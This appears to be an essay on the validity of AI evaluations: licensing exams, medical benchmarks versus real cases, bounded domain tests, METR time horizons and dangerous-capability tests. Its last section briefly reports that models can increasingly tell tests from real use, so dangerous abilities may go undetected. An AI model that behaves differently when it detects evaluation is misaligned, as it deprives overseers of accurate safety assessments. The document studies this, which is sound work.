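GPT-4's result on the US Uniform Bar Examination is the best-known early example. The exam consists of multiple-choice questions, essays and practical tasks such as drafting a letter to a client. The researchers who tested GPT-4 put it at about the 90th percentile of human test-takers, and Hwang and colleagues still repeated that figure in 2026. Eric Martínez challenged the figure in a re-analysis. According to Karp and colleagues, more conservative ways of converting its marks into percentiles put GPT-4 closer to the 40th to 60th percentile.

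In *From KMMLU-REDUX to PRO*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave language models questions from 14 Korean licensing exams and applied the official pass rules as far as possible. Most licences require an average of 60% and at least 40% in every subject. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using extended reasoning, passed 12 of the 14. OpenAI's o1 had slightly higher accuracy (78.1% compared with 77.7%) but passed only 10. The leading models did well in medicine but passed few of the law exams.

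Requiring a minimum score in each subject is one answer to the problem of how to weight subjects. A candidate who scores 95%, 90% and 35% in three subjects averages 73% but fails, because strength in two subjects can't make up for dangerous ignorance of the third. Benchmark makers could also set minimums, though they would have to decide which subjects need one.

In the Polish study, GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and a Polish model called Bielik took the 2025 exam for the National Appeal Chamber. It has 50 multiple-choice questions and a case on which candidates must write a judgment in two hours. The models scored satisfactorily on the questions, but the official examiners failed all their judgments, citing weaknesses including wrong references to the law and poor argument. Karp and colleagues describe the same pattern in earlier work on the Brazilian bar exam, in which models passed the multiple-choice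 stage but did badly at drafting legal documents.

These results are for models from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones have come out since, so the failures don't show what current systems can do. Still, success on an exam's multiple-choice questions was a poor guide to success on its written part, even though both tested the same field of law.

### Preparing a model for the reactor-operator exam

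In a study published in July 2026, Hwang and colleagues tested Gemma 4 31B, an open model small enough to run on one workstation, because nuclear plants often can't send their data to an outside company. The model took 14 real exam papers from 2015 to 2021, seven for each of two reactor types, and passed none of them.

The researchers then trained the model on 3,577 questions from the NRC's banks, with explanations written by a stronger model. They also let it look up passages in official engineering handbooks. The best version passed eight of the 14 exam papers. The table shows its scores by category.

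| Questions | Original model | After training, with handbooks |
|---|---|---|
| All 697 | 51.9% | 79.8% |
| Pressurized water reactors | 52.2% | 80.2% |
| Boiling water reactors | 51.7% | 79.3% |
| Text only | 47.2% | 82.5% |
| With a figure | 71.3% | 68.4% |

A model whose true success rate was exactly 80% would be expected to pass about eight papers, since its chance of passing each one would be close to even. Ranking by passes can also give a different order from ranking by average score. The model averaged slightly higher on pressurized water reactors but passed only three of those papers, compared with five for boiling water reactors. One unusually bad paper explains most of the difference in averages.

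Training raised the score on text questions by 35 points, but the score on questions with a figure fell slightly. That fall could be chance, as there were only 136 such questions. A utility that saw only the overall gain of 28 points might wrongly assume the model had become much better at reading diagrams. Hwang and colleagues report no scores by subject, so the results don't show whether the model does better on thermodynamics than on pumps and valves.

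Human candidates could study the public question banks too, so training on them isn't cheating. Before training the model, the researchers removed every bank question whose wording matched one in the exam papers. They checked the 124 exam questions that had no exact match and found that 93 resembled a training question. Leaving those 93 out hardly changed the average. They didn't run this check on the other 573, so reworded versions of those may have remained in the training set. The score is good evidence of how well the model answers questions like those in the bank. A person with that score would still have had to pass the operating test, and the exam has no questions on emergency procedures or the rules of a particular plant.

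### Exam questions compared with hospital records

Raji, whose 2021 paper argued against general benchmarks, also co-wrote a criticism of medical ones, *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers examined the 100 most cited papers on medical language models and found that 60% used benchmarks built from medical exams. They see no good reason to assume that an exam refined over decades for people serves the same purpose for AI. They want hospitals to check each benchmark against their own records before anyone relies on it.

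Researchers compared seven models' scores on MedQA, a set of USMLE-style questions, with their performance on real cases. For each question whose answer was a drug or a diagnosis, they found ten real patients whose doctors had recorded the same answer in their notes. They then asked the models to choose the drug or diagnosis from the notes. GPT-4 answered 71% of the exam questions correctly but only 28% of the real cases, while Llama 3 scored 54% on the exam and 48% on the real cases. Across the seven models, exam scores and results on real cases were practically uncorrelated.

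Alaa and colleagues also looked at whether a model that answered an exam question correctly did well on the matching patients. GPT-4 was right for 29% of those patients, barely above its overall 28%, and they conclude that a correct exam answer is a poor predictor of performance on similar patients. The link seems stronger for some other models. Their figures imply that Llama 3 was right for 56% of patients after a correct exam answer and 39% after a wrong one, while JSL MedLlama was right for 49% and roughly 18%. How well an exam question predicts performance on similar cases therefore depends on the model.

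The experiment was a pilot, and its results are rough. GPT-4 often gave no answer to the real cases, which lowered its score. Two patients who need the same drug may also have little else in common. Part of the gap probably comes from the exam's format, which supplies a list of possible answers and a short description without irrelevant details. But doctors work without such a list, so the format is part of why the exam is a weak substitute for practice.

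### When patients have to describe their own symptoms

Bean, Payne and colleagues tested another difference between exams and practice in a randomized trial, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). They gave 1,298 UK adults medical scenarios to imagine, such as a sudden severe headache on a night out. Participants had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

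When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. Participants who used the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot groups. The chatbot groups and the control group did not differ significantly in their choice of what to do.

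Participants often left out symptoms, which is partly why the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations. The first message was incomplete in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of which were correct, and participants were not good at picking the right ones.

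The researchers also tested the models on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions and found that the models' scores were largely uncorrelated with participants' results. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while the people using it scored below 20%. When the researchers replaced the participants with simulated patients, played by another language model, the simulated patients did better than the real people, and the two groups' results were at best weakly related.

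Doctors learn under supervision to ask about symptoms that patients forget to mention. An exam question usually provides all the relevant facts, so it doesn't test this skill. A medical board can rely on the rest of a doctor's training to teach this skill, but a company that tests a chatbot only with exam questions can't be sure the chatbot has it.

The trial didn't include a group that could consult a doctor by text, so it doesn't show how much better a doctor would have done. The participants weren't ill, and they used models from 2024. Newer models may ask better questions, but higher exam scores alone would not be good evidence that they do.

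### How far the precedent goes

Licensing exams are good evidence that a finite test can be useful even when the work it covers is open-ended. The Pennsylvania results suggest that scores on a limited number of questions can be related to how patients fare years later, including patients with combinations of illnesses that no question described. Critics of fixed test sets therefore can't rest their case on premise 3, that a test is finite. Exam makers also keep revising their exams rather than relying on one permanent list of questions.

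Premise 4 is unaffected. The exam still has to represent the work, and for doctors, some of the evidence that it does is from outside the exam. Developers can't use that evidence when an AI system takes the same exam. They would need to collect their own, for example by giving the exam to many systems, including some that fail, and comparing the scores with results on the intended work. Success on hospital notes would support using a system for that work, but the trial with the public shows why it might not support letting patients use the system alone.

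Licensing exams are also a limited precedent for testing general capability, because licensing authorities set a separate exam for each profession. A medical licence is not evidence that a doctor can run a reactor or draft a contract. The authorities have never had to certify that a person can do whatever anyone might ask.

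## Tests limited to one domain and one decision

Most buyers of AI systems don't need proof of general ability either. A law firm choosing a research assistant wants to know whether its memos on the firm's own cases will be good enough to use, and can ignore how well the system plans a building project. One reply to the argument from open-ended tasks is therefore that testers should stop trying to measure everything and start from a decision. They would:

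1. state the decision and the options
2. write a rule that settles which tasks bear on it
3. set the highest error rate they will accept, before they see any results
4. sample tasks under the rule and run the whole system on them in working conditions
5. compare the results with the limit

The rule in step 2 lets testers define a sampling frame. Setting the limit in advance stops them from picking a standard that the system happens to meet.

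### A law firm's test with invented data

Reynolds works through such a test for a group of employment lawyers in Ontario. He invented the firm, the system and all the results, so the example illustrates the method but is not evidence about real legal software.

The assistant searches the firm's legal database and drafts one-page memos, which a lawyer checks line by line. The firm wants to use it for two kinds of question: whether a termination clause in an employment contract is enforceable, and how much notice a dismissed employee can reasonably expect.

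The developer reports a high score on a legal benchmark. The benchmark supplies the material needed for each answer, but the assistant has to find the current law itself. Reynolds cites evidence from real products that this difference matters. Companies advertised their legal research tools as free of invented content because the tools searched trusted databases. Researchers later found invented content in the answers to more than 17% of queries for two leading products.

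The firm therefore samples 200 requests of each kind from its own files. Before seeing the assistant's memos, two lawyers list the authorities each memo must cite. A memo is defective if it omits one of these authorities, cites a source that can't be found, or cites a passage that doesn't support its point.

The firm sets a 3% limit on the share of memos that are defective after review. It will approve a kind of request only if the upper 95% confidence bound on the defect rate is below 3% and no reviewed memo cites a source that can't be found. The claim fails if the lower bound is above 3% or such a citation remains. Any other result leaves the question unresolved. The firm also repeats the test with irrelevant cases placed near the top of the assistant's search results.

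| Request and search results | Defective drafts | Defective after review | 95% bound | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination clause, ordinary | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 | At most 2.35% | Supported |
| Termination clause, irrelevant cases added | 46 of 200 | 2 of 200 | At most 3.11% | Unresolved |
| Reasonable notice, ordinary | 52 of 200 | 18 of 200 | At least 5.90% | Defeated |
| Reasonable notice, irrelevant cases added | 61 of 200 | 24 of 200 | At least 8.41% | Defeated |

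With 200 requests, just two defects put the upper bound on the defect rate above the 3% limit. If the true defect rate were 1%, the assistant and its reviewers would have only a 40% chance of passing, compared with 89% if the test used 400 requests. Testers need to choose the sample size and the limit together, or they will often fail to approve a system that is good enough.

### Why the first result doesn't carry over

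Both kinds of request belong to employment law and go through the same assistant and review procedure. The drafts had similar defect rates, 19% on termination clauses and 26% on reasonable notice. Most of the difference between the final memos arose in review. Assuming review introduced no new defects, the lawyers corrected 37 of the 38 defective drafts on termination clauses but only 34 of the 52 on reasonable notice. If they had corrected the same share of both, one or two defective memos on reasonable notice would have remained instead of 18.

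A firm that tested only memos on termination clauses could not have found this problem, however many it sampled. Pooling the two kinds of memo could also hide it. If 90% of requests concerned termination clauses, the overall defect rate would be 1.35%, well under the limit, even though 9% of the memos on reasonable notice were defective.

The good result on termination clauses doesn't validate the developer's benchmark either. The firm tested only one system, so it can't tell whether systems with higher benchmark scores produce fewer defects. Reynolds argues that the firm doesn't need to know this, because it bases its decision on its own sample instead of the benchmark.

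### Failures too rare to observe

No reviewed memo on termination clauses cited a source that couldn't be found, but this doesn't show that the rate is zero. If a failure has probability $p$ on each independent trial, the chance of seeing none in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The upper 95% bound is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 200 trials without a failure, the bound is 1.5%, so as many as 15 memos in a thousand could still contain such a citation. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the firm would need about 3,000 trials if none failed, or about 4,740 if one did.

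At 50 memos a week, 3,000 would take more than a year. If the developer replaced the model in the meantime, the firm would have to start counting again unless it had good reason to think the new model was no worse. The firm could deal with this particular failure more easily by using a program to check that every citation leads to a real source, but a program can't as easily check whether a memo has left out an important case.

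### Tests of professional work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) applies the bounded approach to office work, using tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Other experts compared the models' work with human work without knowing which was which. According to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, Claude Opus 4.1 came very close to matching people in nearly every sector in 2025.

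That result applies to computer-based tasks in which the model receives the full brief and all the files it needs. Transformer notes that models seemed to do worse in occupations that depend on building relationships or working out what a client really wants.

*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) adds 83 tasks from 36 occupations that GDPval leaves out. The median task takes an expert an estimated 4 hours, compared with 2.34 in GDPval, and comes with six reference files instead of one. But the new tasks are not weighted by each occupation's share of GDP, so an average score on them would not estimate performance across the economy.

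The research firm SemiAnalysis got very different results with GDPx, which it released on 2 November 2026. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reports that the best model completed only 12% of the work and that nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. One finance task has the model search about 2,000 files for the facts behind a company purchase. GDPx also covers different fields, chosen for their high value.

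The two results are compatible because the tests use different tasks and conditions. GDPval is the better guide for a company whose staff will give the system a complete brief, while GDPx is better for a company that expects the system to find the relevant documents itself. Neither can replace a sample of the company's own work, because neither test draws its tasks from a complete list of what staff in those fields do.

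### Time horizons for software tasks

METR restricts its estimates of how long a task AI can complete mainly to software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it first estimates how long each task takes a human expert. It then fits a curve to the results of an AI system:

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $P(t)$ is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, and $\beta$ sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The *50% time horizon* $h$ is the task length at which the system is predicted to succeed half the time.

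A buyer who can't tolerate many failures needs a point on the curve with a higher success rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5, but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. If the same curve held at higher success rates, the 95% horizon would be about two minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks to measure one accurately.

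Even the 50% figure is an average over very different tasks. GPT-5's horizon was around 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's tasks are also self-contained, and a program can score them. The people whose completion times set the task lengths had little background knowledge of each project, so a two-hour task is one that might take a new employee two hours. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean a system can do what an experienced employee does in a day.

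### When a bounded domain outgrows its test

Even a test limited to a narrow domain may not last. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks. Its progress report for February (METR, 2026) already described the larger set as nearly saturated.

The results were imprecise because there were too few hard tasks. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so few remained that could show the limit of its ability. The results also became more sensitive to choices in the analysis. In March, METR (2026) described a correction to its statistical model that had lowered recent systems' horizons by up to 20%. In May it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

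METR released a new version with much longer tasks on 20 November 2026. In the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts the horizon of recent models such as GPT-6 Astra at about one working week, doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it would reach four weeks in about seven months. To keep up, METR would need tasks that take people months, and timing people on such tasks is slow and expensive.

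The update also includes more open-ended work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Predicting how soon AI could automate AI research requires evidence about this kind of judgement, which the older tasks hardly measured.

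Replacing a test makes it harder to follow progress. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared the seven systems in its data with results on both earlier versions of METR's test. A doubling of the horizon on the first version corresponded to an increase by a factor of about 2.3 on the second. Part of an apparent acceleration could therefore come from changing the test, though seven systems are too few to measure the effect precisely.

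Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's trend greatly overstates what AI can do in real research. In OpenAI's internal data, the length of real tasks that its systems completed with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. This is a good reason not to use METR's horizon to forecast everyday research work, but it doesn't show that the horizon is wrong for the tasks METR tested.

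METR has also tried a measure designed around a spending decision. Its *expenditure horizon* is the budget at which an AI agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the agent achieves more. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial on a public project to train a small language model as fast as possible. The horizons of six AI models ranged from $0 to $3,300. METR estimated that human work cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, but that figure is very uncertain, and the comparison covers a single project.

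### Tests for dangerous abilities

The UK AI Security Institute tests whether AI systems can carry out cyberattacks. One of its tests, The Last Ones, is a *cyber range*, a simulated computer network for practising attacks. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for five models. Each model had five attempts, and its score was the share of 32 steps it completed. A later version of Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's ranges.

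Completing a range shows that a system can carry out a long attack under those conditions, which may be enough to justify restricting access to the system. The result doesn't give a success rate for other networks, since all 32 steps are on the same network. The range also can't measure how much more a system could do once it has completed every step.

A low score can also be misleading. The institute allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt. McFadyen and colleagues found that larger token budgets substantially improved performance on cybersecurity and several other benchmarks, and they recommend reporting scores over a range of budgets. Otherwise, a tester who allows too little computing power might conclude that a system is harmless when a well-funded attacker could get much better performance from it.

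Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because inconclusive tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Reynolds's law firm similarly withholds approval from a use that remains unresolved.

The most direct test would be a randomized trial in which some novices do harmless laboratory work with a model's help and others do it without. Small trials can easily miss a real effect. If 5% of novices would complete a difficult procedure unaided and 10% would with a model, researchers would need about 435 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The result would apply only to the procedures and models tested, so stronger models would require a new trial.

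### Who chooses the boundary

The decision doesn't fully determine which tasks belong in the test. A law firm could test all employment requests, termination clauses alone, or termination clauses in short contracts. Reynolds acknowledges that an evaluator can keep narrowing a claim until it passes.

Suppose a firm tests 20 narrow kinds of request, each with a true defect rate of exactly 3%. Under Reynolds's rule for defects, each has only a 1.6% chance of passing, but there is a 28% chance that at least one will pass. If the firm reports only that one, the result looks much better than it is. Reynolds recommends writing down the claim and any narrower fallback before the test, and having outsiders examine them. A firm that plans to approve whichever kinds pass can also use a stricter statistical threshold. These precautions don't ensure that the boundary suits everyone the decision affects.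 For example, a test that left out unusual contracts doesn't protect a client who has one.

### Keeping use within the boundary

People tend to use a general-purpose system for more than the task it was approved for. In Reynolds's example, the observed defect rate is 0.5% for the approved requests and 9% for requests about reasonable notice. If lawyers used the assistant for both, the overall rate would pass 3% once about 29% of requests concerned reasonable notice.

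The firm could program the assistant to refuse other requests, though it would need to test how often the filter makes mistakes. The firm could also record how the assistant is used and check a sample of finished memos for defects. Reynolds suggests starting with a trial in which the assistant works alongside the lawyers but nobody sends out its memos.

He also recommends retesting after specified events, such as a new model, a change to the database or the review procedure, or a serious error. A retest usually takes less work than the original test because the firm can reuse its definitions and scoring rules. If the developer won't say when it changes the model, the firm may have to approve fewer uses or none.

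Monitoring is a poor substitute for testing when a single failure could do great harm. Reynolds writes that letting a high-stakes system cause harm in order to find out whether it is safe "simply relocates the cost of uncertainty".

### Combining several measures

Several bounded measures can cover more of a decision than one, but testers can't just multiply or average the results. In another of Reynolds's hypothetical examples, a model answers 90% of questions about supplied texts correctly, and lawyers catch 99% of invented citations. Despite these high figures, a fifth of the final memos will be defective if the system leaves out an important case in 20% of memos and nobody checks for omissions.

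METR combined measures more carefully when it studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR examined benchmark results, computing records and interviews between August and October 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at nearly twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

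The increase was 1.9 times on the benchmark index, but staff using the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Averaging the two figures would have been meaningless. METR gave the staff estimates very little weight, because people had answered quickly and because faster individuals don't make a whole company faster by the same amount.

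Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful before the report was published, so outsiders can't fully check METR's judgement. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it might overstate the improvement.

Costa reviewed 16 approaches to measuring AI progress, including tests of reliability, cost and results in actual workplaces, and found that none could replace the others. Of the 71 measurements in his own data, 52 came from METR's time-horizon programme. Those 52 share tasks and methods, so a mistake in the programme could affect all of them. A new measurement from an independent group would be more useful than another from the same source.

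### Decisions without a boundary

A developer that releases a general-purpose system to the public can't limit its tests to one task, because it doesn't know what people will try. It can test whether the system helps with cyberattacks or biological weapons, but passing those tests is little evidence about dangers nobody thought to test for. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous abilities may go undetected even when developers do test for them, partly because models can increasingly distinguish tests from actual use. A developer can release the system gradually and watch for new kinds of misuse, but it still has to make the first release without knowing everything the system could do, and it can't recall a model it has published for anyone to download.

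Claims about general economic ability have the same problem. OpenAI's definition of AGI refers to most economically valuable work, and a test of a single occupation can't show that a system meets it. Testers could add more bounded tests, but the expert time required would grow quickly. Assessing one version of one system on 200 tasks from each of the 923 occupations in O*NET, at one hour of expert time per task, would take 184,600 hours, or about 100 people working for a year.
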